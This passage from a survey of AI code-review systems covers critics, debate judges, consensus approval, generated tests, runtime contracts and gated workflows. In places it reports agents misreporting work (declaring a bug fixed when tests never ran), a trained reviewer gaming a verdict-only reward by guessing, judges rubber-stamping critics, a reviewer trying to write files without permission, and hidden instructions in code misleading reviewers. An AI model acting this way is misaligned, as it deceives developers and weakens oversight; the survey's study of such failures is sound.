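The best example of the critic helping is a bug in the plotting library matplotlib, where clearing one of several linked charts made hidden axis labels reappear. Claude Code alone and MARS both let the reset erase the settings and then restored them, in patches of 45 and 50 lines, and both failed the hidden tests. AR's reviewer began with the same mistake, but the critic caught it immediately. The writer agent then changed the reset itself, in about 20 lines, and passed the tests.

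In the harmful case, an issue in astropy, an astronomy library, asked for one new option in the code that writes tables. Claude Code alone added it in 24 lines and passed the tests. During AR's planning, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the reading function separately, and the critic didn't object that this was outside the request. The writer agent added a new reading method and removed an existing setting, and the patch failed. The three permitted replies wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, because they require evidence that a finding is true, not that it is relevant. Qiu and Gill suggest a critic that checks scope.

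Their claim that AR had the highest score on all three benchmarks combines two versions of the protocol. The plain version led on LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified but came last on SWE-PRBench. The repaired version led on SWE-PRBench, the only benchmark on which they tested it. Every agent in every experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well behind the best models. A different model as critic might not share the reviewer's misreadings. In a small test of mixed models by Wang and colleagues, a Mixtral author with GPT-3.5 in all the reviewing roles scored higher than the other combinations, including Mixtral in every role.

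### Leaving the decision to a judge

In AR, the two agents must settle their disagreement themselves. In another design, a third model decides after both sides have argued. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this design on 976 programming-contest problems. A strong model wrote a program, and a critic running the same model said whether it agreed that the program was correct. After both had argued, a judge, usually a weaker model, gave the verdict. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the writer defended its program without a critic.

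The table gives debate's gain over consultancy in macro-F1, which averages the judge's F1 on correct and on incorrect programs.

| Writer and critic | Judge | Judge's prompt | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 1.9 (not significant) |
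| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Original | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Original | −0.2 (not significant) |

The 14-point gain came mostly from the judge endorsing fewer wrong programs. With a simpler prompt, the gain halved because the judge did better without a critic; debate did not get worse. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right programs from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. They call this a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings, two of them on logic puzzles.

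If they are right, AR's design isn't promising, since its reviewer and critic are the same model with the same information. The closest match in the table is the Qwen3.5-122B judge, which gained at most 3.3 points. The back-and-forth may not help much either. A judge that saw only the program and the critic's opening scored 0.846, compared with 0.833 after the full exchange. In a version of AR that used less compute, the critic would comment once and a separate agent would decide. The reviewer would then have no chance to talk the critic out of a real bug.

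The debate transcripts also show that agents can cite code incorrectly. In one, a program printed 4 instead of 1 for input 0. The critic named that input, but the judge responded with a table showing a special case for 0 that the program didn't contain, and approved the program with 99% confidence. In another, the critic traced a correct program line by line, left out a line that lowered a counter, and rejected the program. When the writer pointed out the omission, the critic repeated the same trace. Across the three code pairings, critics rejected a correct program in 3.0% to 10.7% of all cases.

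Requiring citations helps only if somebody checks them. A script can confirm that a quoted line exists, which would have exposed the imaginary special case, but someone has to read the code again or run it to check that the agent understood the line.

Adding a critic can make a judge check less. In a sample of its correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic and 16–31% with one. The Qwen3.5-35B judge nearly always did some checking but may still have relied on the critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a June update, reports that judge's recall as 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the difference arises because critics are more often wrong on hard problems, but the researchers think the judge was probably "just rubber stamping".

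An earlier experiment went much worse. In February, Elasky and Nakasako had two GPT-5-mini agents each write a program and debate, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. The judge endorsed 90% of the wrong programs, compared with 30% when it saw the programs without arguments. They suggested that when two confident debaters answer each other's objections, the judge concludes that at least one must be right. The May paper instead attributes the result to faulty tests and ambiguous specifications in the benchmark. Its audit found problems in 57% of the original tasks, including one that called both ends of a date range inclusive but expected one day too few. Under either explanation, the February result is not good evidence about how debate works on well-specified code.

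### Approval by consensus

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) proposes letting agents approve most changes, including ordinary features, fixes and updates, without a human reviewer. Humans would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. The case against mandatory human review is fairly good. Developers at large companies spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, feedback often takes more than a day, and comments are more often about style and small improvements than deep bugs. Agents also write code faster than people can read it, so a person who has to approve everything either delays the work or approves changes without looking closely.

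Monperrus proposes guarding against an agent that silently approves a defect by running several independent agents, perhaps with different models and prompts, and requiring them to agree before sign-off. Agents should also be able to say they don't know.

Independence is essential here. If the agents talk until they agree, one confident rebuttal can produce the consensus, as in AR's second failure. They would have to record their verdicts before reading one another's, as MARS reviewers do. Even then, consensus between weak reviewers isn't worth much. On Cuadron and Gupta's hard repository changes, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted most of the wrong changes and GPT-6 Astra rejected most of the correct ones. If their mistakes were independent, the two together would give these results:

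| | Both approve | They disagree | Both reject |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct changes | 38% | 57% | 5% |
| Wrong changes | 31% | 55% | 14% |

If people settled the disagreements, they would still have to review more than half of all changes, and nearly a third of the wrong ones would merge without human review. Routine changes are easier to judge than these, so the figures in practice could be much better. But if reviewers made the same mistakes, more wrong changes would get through. Monperrus acknowledges that models may share blind spots, and that nobody has a complete defence against instructions hidden in code. Every reviewer that reads a file sees the same misleading comments, so adding reviewers doesn't make their errors independent.

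Monperrus offers no new experiment, and much of the evidence for agents' abilities is their success at fixing issues on SWE-bench. Judging code is a different skill from fixing it, and Cuadron and Gupta's agents were much better at fixing it. The proposal needs a test that compares human reviewers with groups of agents on the same changes, both sound and defective. Human reviewers might not do well, since they had approved every change that led to the incidents in Datadog's test of Codex.

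Monperrus's proposed sign-off would combine the agents' agreement with test coverage, security scans and style checks. A failed check could block a bad change even if every agent had approved it.

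## Tests and counterexamples in place of opinion

In Adversarial Review, a critic can win an argument by citing a line of code, but neither agent has to run anything. Guo and colleagues call a disputed claim groundable if the reviewer has access to an independent check that can settle it. The check must expose a real defect without reporting the same defect in correct code. The claim that `parseExpiry` returns 0 on malformed input is groundable because anyone can call the function with a malformed value, while the claim that the function belongs in another module is not groundable.

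*INDICT* (Le, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gave its critics web search and a code interpreter so that their critiques could draw on outside results. The newer experiments measure how much such checks improve a reviewer's verdict and how often a system can produce them.

### Testimony, notes and checks

Guo and colleagues sort the evidence a reviewer might receive by who has verified it. Testimony is what the writer agent reports about its own work, including test output in its log. Structured evidence is material that a program has organised but not verified, such as a list of risky-looking edits or a model's guess at what is missing. Grounded evidence comes from a check that the review system ran itself.

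They collected 411 traces, each recording an agent's attempt to resolve an issue in an open-source project. They labeled each trace by removing any tests the agent had added and running the project's official tests on the agent's patch.

| Writer agent and language | Traces | Correct patches | Defective patches | No change submitted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4, Python | 154 | 53 | 85 | 16 |
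| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Python | 59 | 15 | 34 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4, nine other languages | 78 | 38 | 0 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Python | 120 | 23 | 0 | 97 |

Of the 85 defective GPT-5.4 patches, 76 left out something the issue required, and 9 broke something that had worked. Omissions are hard to catch in review because a missing check doesn't appear in the diff.

One patch was meant to make Django's `isnull` filter reject any value except True or False. GPT-5.4 added a guard, `self.rhs not in (True, False)`, which looks right but lets the number 1 through because `1 == True` in Python. The agent had written a test using the value 1 that would have exposed the mistake, but when it tried to run the test, the test program found nothing to run, and the agent finished anyway. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, saw only the issue and the patch and voted to accept five times out of five.

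Even with the full trace, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model caught only 17% of omissions. Reviewers did better when told what to look for. Researchers deleted one branch of the logic from each of 15 patches, and naming the missing piece raised Llama's detection rate from 7% to 100% and GPT-4.1's from 53% to 100%. A real review system has to guess what is missing, and its guesses also make reviewers more suspicious of correct patches.

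### Notes against official test results

Six reviewers judged 122 GPT-5.4 traces that the researchers had set aside, once from structured evidence and once with the official test results added. In the table, "caught" is the share of the 90 defective submissions a reviewer rejected, and "false rejection" is the share of the 32 correct patches it rejected.

| Reviewer | Caught, unchecked notes | False rejection, unchecked notes | Caught, official results | False rejection, official results |
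|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

Reviewers who saw only the patch accepted almost every one. Adding unchecked notes made them reject more patches, both correct and incorrect, and no reviewer's detection rate exceeded its false rejection rate by more than ten percentage points. In the Django case, the notes happened to include a warning that the guard might behave oddly with 0 and 1, and Llama rightly rejected the patch. But with such notes, Llama also rejected about three-quarters of the correct patches.

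The official test results broke this link, and two reviewers judged all 122 traces correctly. But the same tests had produced the labels, so the reviewers were effectively reading the answer, and a short script would also have scored 100%. Guo and colleagues present the experiment as an upper bound on what better evidence could achieve.

Some models still got the answer wrong. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model rejected 47% of the correct patches, whereas the 8-billion-parameter Llama rejected none. In 173 of the 198 mistaken rejections that the researchers audited, the evidence Qwen cited contradicted its conclusion. Llama made the same mistake on a correct PHP patch in another set. In all five of its votes, it rejected the patch on the grounds that the official tests had failed, when they had passed. In one vote, it changed "passed" to "failed" in the line it quoted. Farrag also cites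 a study in which telling two model judges that all tests had passed did not significantly change their verdicts. If a test result is decisive, letting a program act on it is safer than having a model interpret it.

Model size didn't predict quality well with either kind of evidence. Qwen3 235B, the largest model of known size, caught the fewest defects when it had only notes. But the six models come from different families and generations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

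### A test that must fail first

A deployed reviewer has no official tests for the change in front of it. Guo and colleagues therefore built a version that writes its own, and stops at the first step that yields a decision:

1. If the agent submitted no change, reject.
2. If static analysis finds an error that the patch caused, such as an undefined name, reject.
3. Have Gemini 2.5 Pro write a test from the issue and the patch, in up to three attempts. Run the test on the unpatched code and discard it unless it fails there because the requested behaviour is missing. Then run it on the patched code. Reject the patch if the test still fails, and accept it if the test passes.
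4. If nothing has settled the matter, let Llama 3.1 8B vote five times, with "uncertain" as an option.

The test must fail on the old code, because a test that passes there can't show whether the patch made the change requested in the issue. It must also fail for the right reason, since a missing package would make any test fail. In one case, the requested change was for Django to give uploaded files consistent permissions, with 644 as the default. The generated test failed on the old code because a file had permissions of 600, then passed on the patched code, and the system correctly accepted the patch.

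The rule discards any test that passes on the old code and fails on the new, though such a test is the clearest evidence of a regression. A team using the rule would therefore also have to run the project's existing tests.

The researchers froze the design and ran it once on 121 of the held-out traces. It caught 76% of defective submissions but rejected 66% of correct patches. On the Gemini traces the rates were 80% and 67%. The published rates for the first set imply these counts:

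| | Accepted | Rejected | Undecided | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct patches | 4 | 21 | 7 | 32 |
| Defective submissions | 15 | 68 | 6 | 89 |

These verdicts barely distinguished defective submissions from sound ones. About 76% of the rejected submissions were defective, compared with 74% of all submissions. Of the 19 submissions the system accepted, 15 were defective. The system was wrong in 33% of its decisions, while rejecting every submission would have been wrong 26% of the time.

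Llama made 19 of the 21 false rejections in the fourth step, where it received the 85 cases left after the first three steps had settled 36. The generated tests did better, but only when they failed. A patch was defective 82% of the time when a test still failed on the patched code, but correct only 30% of the time when the test passed. Guo and colleagues conclude that a failure can support a rejection but that one passing test can't establish correctness. Even the 82% is a modest improvement if about three-quarters of the patches at that step were already defective.

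The tests were often wrong. One checked only part of what a Django issue required, so an incomplete patch passed. Another checked for behaviour that the issue hadn't requested, so both the agent's patch and the project's fix failed. The researchers could identify the second kind because they had that fix, which a deployed system wouldn't have. They also reran 18 failed tests in more faithful copies of the projects' environments, but this settled no further cases.

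Llama 3.1 8B is a very weak reviewer by current standards, and a better one would probably reject fewer correct patches. On a sample of 40 traces, GPT-4.1 with tools was wrong in 36% of its decisions, compared with 46% for the automated procedure, but it decided only 55% of the cases. It barely used the tools, running fewer than one command per trace on average.

Reviewers that can run code look more useful when they return findings for the writer to act on. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave seven coding models a separate reviewer, Qwen3.7-Plus, which started in a fresh session and could run its own checks in the writer's workspace. Depending on its instructions, the reviewer raised average accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and by 3.9 to 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. Costs rose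 by at most 25%. But every version of the reviewer could run code, so the experiment doesn't show how much that ability contributed. Refusing to let the writer finish and telling it to continue, without giving it any findings, raised accuracy by up to 6.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, at about 1.5 times the original cost.

### Returning an input that breaks the program

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a model called ARBITER to support its criticisms with failing inputs. ARBITER reviews programs written for programming contests. It is given the problem and one program, and it can run its own tests but has no access to the official tests or a correct solution. It returns a verdict and a diagnosis in prose. If the verdict is that the program fails, it usually also returns a counterexample generator, a short program that prints an input meant to make the reviewed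 program fail. A separate judge runs the generator, checks that the input is legal under the problem's rules, and compares the reviewed program's behaviour with that of a correct solution.

The researchers rewarded the model mostly for counterexamples that worked. On a defective program, it earned 0.05 for the right verdict, 0.05 for a generator that ran, 0.10 for a legal input, 0.75 if the input broke the program, and 0.05 for the right type of failure. It earned 1.00 for correctly accepting a program and nothing for its prose. The researchers had also tried rewarding the verdict alone. Because 85% of the training programs were defective, the model could score well by guessing. Its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to less than one, and its accuracy on new programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

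Before training, the underlying model broke 16.1% of defective programs without tools and 40.6% with them. After training, it broke 62.7%. GPT-5.5 broke 81.5% without any tools, but its output cost about 65 times as much per program. Some of ARBITER's counterexamples broke programs that had passed all the official tests. One such program used 0 to mean that no minimum had been set, although 0 was also a legal minimum, and a three-line input triggered the bug.

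Deng and colleagues then tested which part of the review helped a writer most. Two models revised their programs for 30 contest problems using different kinds of feedback. The table gives the average of each program's best score out of 100 from up to eight submissions.

| Feedback | Qwen3.6, easy | Qwen3.6, medium | Qwen3.6, hard | GPT-OSS, easy | GPT-OSS, medium | GPT-OSS, hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
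| None, only the previous code | 93.6 | 59.8 | 16.6 | 89.6 | 81.6 | 28.5 |
| Official verdict and score | 98.1 | 64.7 | 17.4 | 94.3 | 86.0 | 35.5 |
| ARBITER's verdict and generator | 92.5 | 65.9 | 13.4 | 96.8 | 84.1 | 35.8 |
| ARBITER's verdict and diagnosis | 100.0 | 69.0 | 20.1 | 95.4 | 89.2 | 39.1 |
| All three parts | 95.8 | 67.7 | 19.3 | 96.0 | 88.6 | 38.3 |

When the researchers also counted results with a single submission, the prose diagnosis led to better repairs than the generator in 10 of 12 comparisons, and adding the generator to the diagnosis lowered the score in 9. So prose can be more useful for repair, at least when the reviewer has been running the code. The test slightly disadvantaged counterexamples, because the writer received the generator's source code rather than the failing input and its wrong output.

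Checking counterexamples was a much better way to tell which diagnoses to trust. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of ARBITER's diagnoses and found 332 correct, 65 incorrect and 3 too vague to use. Of the incorrect diagnoses, 37 claimed a bug in a program with full marks, without a working counterexample. When diagnoses came with a counterexample, the counterexample worked for 71.6% of the correct ones and 10.3% of the others. If a reviewer made 100 complaints with counterexamples and 70 were correct, keeping only those whose counterexample worked would leave about 50 correct complaints and 3 false ones. This would raise precision from 70% to 94% but discard about 20 real bugs.

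A team reviewing a pull request would find this filter harder to run. Crashes and endless loops are easy to see, but most of ARBITER's successful counterexamples made a program print a wrong answer. Recognising a wrong answer requires knowing the right one, and ordinary projects rarely have a correct solution to compare against. They may also lack a rule for which inputs are legal. In PROBE, Paina and colleagues told the models that checked findings to confirm a bug only if the faulty code was reachable in practice, even when a demonstration worked. The models could not reject a finding just because they had failed to build a demonstration, but they had to mark it as low confidence if they confirmed it by reasoning alone.

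### Taking away the reviewer's veto

Deekshith, Prabha and colleagues (2026), in *ExecuGraph*, describe a system in which an evaluator runs the program in a restricted environment after a planner, a writer and a reviewer have finished. Only the evaluator's result decides whether the system accepts the code, so prose review can't block it. If another agent then optimises the program, the evaluator runs again, and the system keeps the earlier version if the new one fails.

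The researchers removed the reviewer's veto after a confident but mistaken reviewer blocked correct code during development. They also cite a benchmark in which 13 model judges rating the coherence of text changed between 8.5% and 61.3% of their decisions when the prompt was reworded without changing its meaning.

Removing the reviewer left the pass rate on 30 textbook problems unchanged at 76.7%. This is weak evidence about the value of review, because the published algorithm never passes the review to the writer. A retry uses the problem, the plan and the error message from the failed run. A fairer test would have let the writer read the comments while the evaluator still made the final decision.

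The value of the other agents is also doubtful. A single writer that retried after failed tests scored 6.7 points higher than the full system and took about 13 seconds per problem instead of 113. None of the differences in pass rate were statistically significant, and the main model had only seven billion parameters. Every problem also came with ready-made tests, so the experiments never used the system's option to have a model write tests when there are none. Guo and colleagues' version struggled with that step.

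### Turning review comments into tests

Tests can also measure how useful a prose review is. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan et al., 2026) introduces c-CRAB, a benchmark that converts human comments on pull requests into tests. GPT-5.2 filtered out small talk and vague remarks, then wrote a test for each remaining comment. The test had to fail on the code under review and pass on the later version that addressed the comment. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, then had to make the test pass using the human comment, without seeing the test. Of 1,313 comments, 234 remained.

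The researchers scored each review tool by giving its comments to the same Claude Code agent, letting the agent revise the code, and running the tests. One reviewer of a Telegram library noticed that a function would crash on the input `[1]` when it should return False. Codex described the same problem in quite different words, so measures that compare wording gave its comment a low score, but the agent's revision passed the test.

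| Review tool | Comments made | Passed, tests that run the code (42) | Passed, tests that inspect its text (192) | Passed, all 234 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 1,336 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin | 1,344 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 524 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 324 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

Together, the four tools passed 41.5% of the tests. The human comments scored 100%, but only because the researchers had discarded every comment that didn't lead to a passing revision. The scores measure agreement with people rather than accuracy. Two annotators read 92 of the tools' comments and judged 77 useful.

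Only 42 of the tests run the code. The other 192 check its text, for example by searching for a particular name, and they can fail a reasonable alternative. In one pull request, a human reviewer worried that a 200-character database field would run out of space and asked for an unlimited `TextField`. Claude Code raised the same problem but suggested a higher limit or a note explaining the constraint. The revision failed because the test looked for the word `TextField`. The researchers defend this result, arguing that only the human's suggestion fixed the root cause. They may be right about this field, but the test checks for one person's preferred fix. Most of the difference between the tools comes from the tests that check text, since three of the four tools passed exactly the same share of the tests that run the code.

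### What a passing test leaves open

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a passing test suite covers only the tested behaviour under the tested conditions. Gao (2026) gives an example from Django in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*. Programs can call `flush()` to send their output immediately, but one of Django's output wrappers ignored the call. A Qwen model added flushing to the wrapper's `write()` function, but explicit calls to `flush()` still did nothing. The official test writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes more text and checks whether any flush has happened. The writes had caused one, so the test passed. The patch also crashed on output objects that can't flush, which had worked until then. Another model's correct repair produced the same results on the official tests.

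A test can also fail to run. On a different Django issue, an agent's edit used an undefined name in a function that the test program needed to start. Neither of the two requested test suites ran, but the agent declared the bug fixed. A review system should record this as no result, because it doesn't show whether the edit fixed the bug.

A generated test may also repeat the writer's misunderstanding of the task. Guo and colleagues tried to avoid this by having a different model write the tests, but on the Gemini traces the writer and the test generator were both Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even two different models can misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. Requiring the test to fail on the old code doesn't help, because a test of the wrong behaviour can fail there too. A machine-checked proof can cover every input, but someone still has to state the requirement correctly.

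Unwritten requirements are even harder to test. A test generator working from an issue can't be expected to account for customers who rely on an undocumented file format, or for another team's plan to delete the module next month. The tools in c-CRAB did worst on comments about design and documentation, which often depend on a project's own conventions. A test could show that a prototype without error handling crashes on bad input, but not whether its developer needs to fix the crash.

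## Fixed workflows and runtime contracts around the reviewer

A review can fail even if the reviewer agent makes no mistake about the code, because the program that runs the reviewer may cut off its input or stop it halfway. The output can still look like a review that found nothing wrong. Several systems guard against this by controlling what the reviewer receives, what it may do and when its answer counts, while leaving the judgement about the code to the model.

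### What counts as a completed review

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, describe a runtime contract, a list of conditions that software checks while the system runs. It belongs to OpenTerminalAgent, Xu's program for running Codex, Claude and other coding agents through one interface. After one agent answers a request, an agent from another company reviews the answer. The review is advisory, and the user already has the answer when it arrives. The program counts a review as complete only if it meets every condition that applies:

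| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Separate provider | The reviewer draws on a different company's usage allowance from the writer's |
| Time limit | The reviewer finishes before a deadline, and nobody has cancelled it |
| No changes to the code | The reviewer starts without permission to write files |
| Full delivery | All of the material reaches the reviewer |
| Typed failures | The reviewer returns a usable verdict, or the program records a named failure such as a timeout or malformed output |
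| Stored record | The program saves evidence about each attempt, such as its exit status and whether the input arrived in full |

These conditions show that the reviewer had a fair chance to find something, which a report of "no findings" can't show by itself. They don't make a finding more likely to be true.

To test the third condition, Xu and Chen told both reviewers to write files in disposable repositories. Claude had no tools for writing files. Codex tried to write in all five of its trials and failed each time. No repository changed, but ten trials are too few to rule out an occasional successful write.

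### A crash that looked like a clean review

Earlier versions of the program had three faults that let a failed review count as a success. In one, the program accepted a reviewer's reply that it saw no problems, even though the reviewer had received only part of the material. In one test, just 1% of the text had arrived. In another fault, the program recorded a review as completed even though someone had cancelled it while the program was closing the reviewer's process.

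The third fault was that the old program counted a review as complete if the verdict was correctly formatted, even if the reviewer agent had crashed. For example, a reviewer checking an answer about `parseExpiry` could write a valid verdict with no findings and then crash, and the program would accept the review. By convention, a program exits with status 0 if it succeeded and another number if it failed. The repaired program therefore records a crash whenever the reviewer's exit status isn't zero, whatever the reviewer wrote. A zero status alone doesn't show that the review is complete, because a reviewer can exit normally and return nothing.

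The stricter rule will sometimes discard a sound review, for example if the reviewer finishes its work but crashes while cleaning up. Replacing that review takes one more call. The old rule's mistakes are harder to notice. Suppose 10 of 100 reviews crash after a clean verdict, and 36 of the other 90 find a real problem. Under the old rule, the recorded problem rate would be 36% instead of 40%, and ten answers would appear to have passed even though their reviews never properly finished.

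The fault affected Xu and Chen's own research. They were testing whether a small model could predict which answers didn't need a review, and had collected 25 observations when they discovered it. Every version of their collection program had the fault, and none had saved the exit status. They couldn't tell whether any of the 25 reviews had crashed, so they set all 25 aside, along with two pending records, and started again. By 7 October 2026 they had eight new observations, each with a recorded exit status.

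The researchers reproduced these faults with simulated reviewers, so the tests don't show how often the faults occur in normal use. The faults are also specific to one program, and Xu may benefit if people adopt it. The repairs are hard for outsiders to check because the program's source code isn't public.

### Twenty reviewed answers

In the pilot of the contract, 20 of 23 attempts produced both a complete answer and a complete review. A fresh session of Claude Opus 5 then checked the claims against the source code, without being told which model had written what. It judged that 8 of the 20 reviews contained at least one finding that would materially improve the answer (95% confidence interval 19% to 64%).

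Codex produced such a finding in six of its ten reviews of Claude, and Claude in two of its ten reviews of Codex. The two groups had different tasks, so these counts can't be used to rank the reviewers. Claude's median review took 117.5 seconds, longer than the 77.7 seconds Codex took to answer. Codex's median review took 24.7 seconds, compared with 282.9 seconds for Claude's answers.

An agent wrote all the tasks, which asked for read-only analysis of a single codebase. Nobody changed any code in response to the reviews, so the pilot can't show whether the reviews would have improved the code. It does suggest that the contract is practical, since the reviewer reviewed all 20 answers without changing a file or timing out.

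### Fixed steps and a filter that can only delete

The contract doesn't control how a reviewer reads the code. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCodeReview*, describe a system from Alibaba that does. It reviews a pull request in four steps:

1. Fixed rules select the files and give each one a checklist for its type. The program skips generated code, test fixtures and any file whose diff would fill more than 80% of the model's context window.
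2. A separate agent reviews each file, in at most 30 rounds. It has six tools, which let it read up to 500 lines at a time, find files, search the repository, view another file's diff, submit a comment, and finish. It has no command line, so it can't run tests.
3. The program works out which line each comment refers to by matching the code that the agent quoted. It asks a model for help only if the matching fails.
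4. A filter, which is the same model in a new role, compares the comments with the diff. It may delete a comment that the diff contradicts, but it may not add or rewrite one.

The filter sees less than the reviewer did. If the line in `parseExpiry` that raises an error is in the diff, the filter can delete the false claim that the function returns 0. If the error comes from a helper function in another file, the filter must keep the claim, because the reviewer may have seen evidence that the filter can't. This filter can't introduce a speculative bug, unlike the critic in Adversarial Review, which can add missed bugs even though it is limited to three permitted replies.

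Two of the fixed rules can leave gaps. One skips very large diffs, so some of the biggest changes get no review. The other keeps every comment when the program can't parse the filter's reply. This avoids discarding real findings, but a team should also record the parsing failure, because unfiltered comments look the same as filtered ones.

Li and colleagues tested the system on 200 pull requests with 1,505 known issues that engineers had verified. They compared it with the built-in review commands of Claude Code and Codex, using the same models. A judge model decided which comments matched a known issue.

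| Model | Review system | Precision | Recall | F1 | Comments | Tokens per review | Time per review |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenCodeReview | 33.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 889 | 385,000 | 1m 23s |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 7.2% | 28.9% | 11.6% | 5,980 | 5,664,000 | 13m 06s |
| Qwen3.7-Max | OpenCodeReview | 25.2% | 18.3% | 21.2% | 1,096 | 625,000 | 4m 41s |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Claude Code | 8.2% | 23.4% | 12.2% | 4,260 | 5,153,000 | 8m 06s |
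| GPT-5.5 | OpenCodeReview | 32.1% | 15.5% | 21.0% | 728 | 422,000 | 2m 51s |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 27.8% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 266 | 525,000 | 2m 58s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenCodeReview | 37.8% | 11.7% | 17.9% | 465 | 352,000 | 1m 06s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 15.9% | 12.7% | 14.1% | 1,200 | 2,062,000 | 5m 38s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenCodeReview | 30.6% | 12.7% | 17.9% | 624 | 394,000 | 6m 28s |
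| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Code | 8.3% | 16.1% | 10.9% | 2,945 | 5,450,000 | 14m 24s |
| GLM-5.1 | OpenCodeReview | 28.9% | 15.7% | 20.4% | 820 | 743,000 | 4m 11s |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 8.4% | 20.8% | 11.9% | 3,742 | 4,038,000 | 14m 10s |

OpenCodeReview had higher precision and F1 with every model, and it used 5 to 15 times fewer tokens than Claude Code. But Claude Code found more of the known issues in all five of its comparisons. With Opus 4.6, it found 134 more known issues but also made about 5,000 more comments that matched none, or roughly 37 for each extra issue found. Few teams would accept that trade-off for ordinary code, though some might for code that handles payments.

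The researchers credit the filter for much of the precision, but they never ran the system without it, so the fixed file selection, the checklists or the limited tools could explain the gain equally well. They also argue that fixed steps make reviews more consistent across runs, but they don't report how often repeated reviews of the same pull request agreed. Several of them helped build the benchmark. As in other tests that compare comments with a list of known issues, an unmatched comment may still be correct.

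### Messages with fixed fields

OpenCodeReview's agents submit comments through a tool with fixed fields instead of discussing them in prose. Few researchers have studied what such formats contribute. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 academic and industry studies published up to 2025. Five of the studies reported failures in coordinating the agents, and only two (1.75%), one of them not peer-reviewed, proposed replacing free prose with structured, machine-readable messages.

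*MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) covers multi-agent systems with free-form, semi-structured and structured messages. It found that automatic prompt optimisation has more potential when the messages have an explicit shared structure. It doesn't show whether structured messages would improve a reviewer without that optimisation.

A program can reject a message that lacks a file name or a line number, but a finding with every field filled in can still be false.

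### Rules for moving between stages

Structured messages also let a program control what happens next. A state machine does this with a list of stages and rules for moving between them, and it can prevent the extra reviews that *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* recorded after approval. The same paper cites an experiment in which software enforced the limits on a loop between an author agent and a reviewer agent. The loop completed about as many files as a larger multi-agent workflow, at about a third of the cost per file.

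How much a state machine guarantees depends on what decides whether its rules are satisfied. In *CodeMeepo* (2026), a system that translates code into another language, a controller moves between stages by testing conditions on its stored data. The system's validator agent may run the tests and write a report, but its instructions forbid it to edit the code or the tests. *StateM* (2026), whose title reports 95.3% accuracy on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, gives an example with looser rules. The coding agent in that example can leave the review stage if the review passed or if it has written down the remaining problems. These conditions are written in English, so whether the agent follows the right order still depends on how a model interprets them.

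*XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a language for writing workflows that can be read as documents and run as programs. In one sample workflow, only the reviewer may fill in a field called `review_passed`, and a human must confirm it before later stages can use it. A writer agent therefore can't approve its own work by claiming that it passed review.

XFlow raised a simple coding agent's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified from 77.4% to 79.8%, or about 12 more issues out of 500. That is a small gain on a benchmark with many faulty tests, but one case shows how the rules can help. An agent fixing a Django login form turned a number into text, which made a local test fail. Without XFlow, the agent submitted the patch anyway. With XFlow, the program refused the submission until a local check passed, and the agent corrected the mistake. XFlow can require a passing check before submission,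 but the result still depends on the quality of the check the agent chooses.

Another rule stops an old approval from covering new code. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the workflow behind MewDesign, a commercial design product. Every approval names an exact commit (a saved version of the code). If anyone adds a commit, the approval, the review and the test results all expire. In one recorded case, a new commit arrived after approval and the workflow blocked reuse of the earlier results.

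Pang and colleagues examined five pull requests that reached this stage. Three went on to a test release and two stopped before merging. They had no comparison group, so the study shows that the method can work in production but not that it prevents more bugs. They are unusually clear about which rules the software enforces. The software checks the commit automatically, but the code could still change between the check and the merge. Some limits on what an agent may do exist only in its written instructions.

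### Preventing agents from waiting forever

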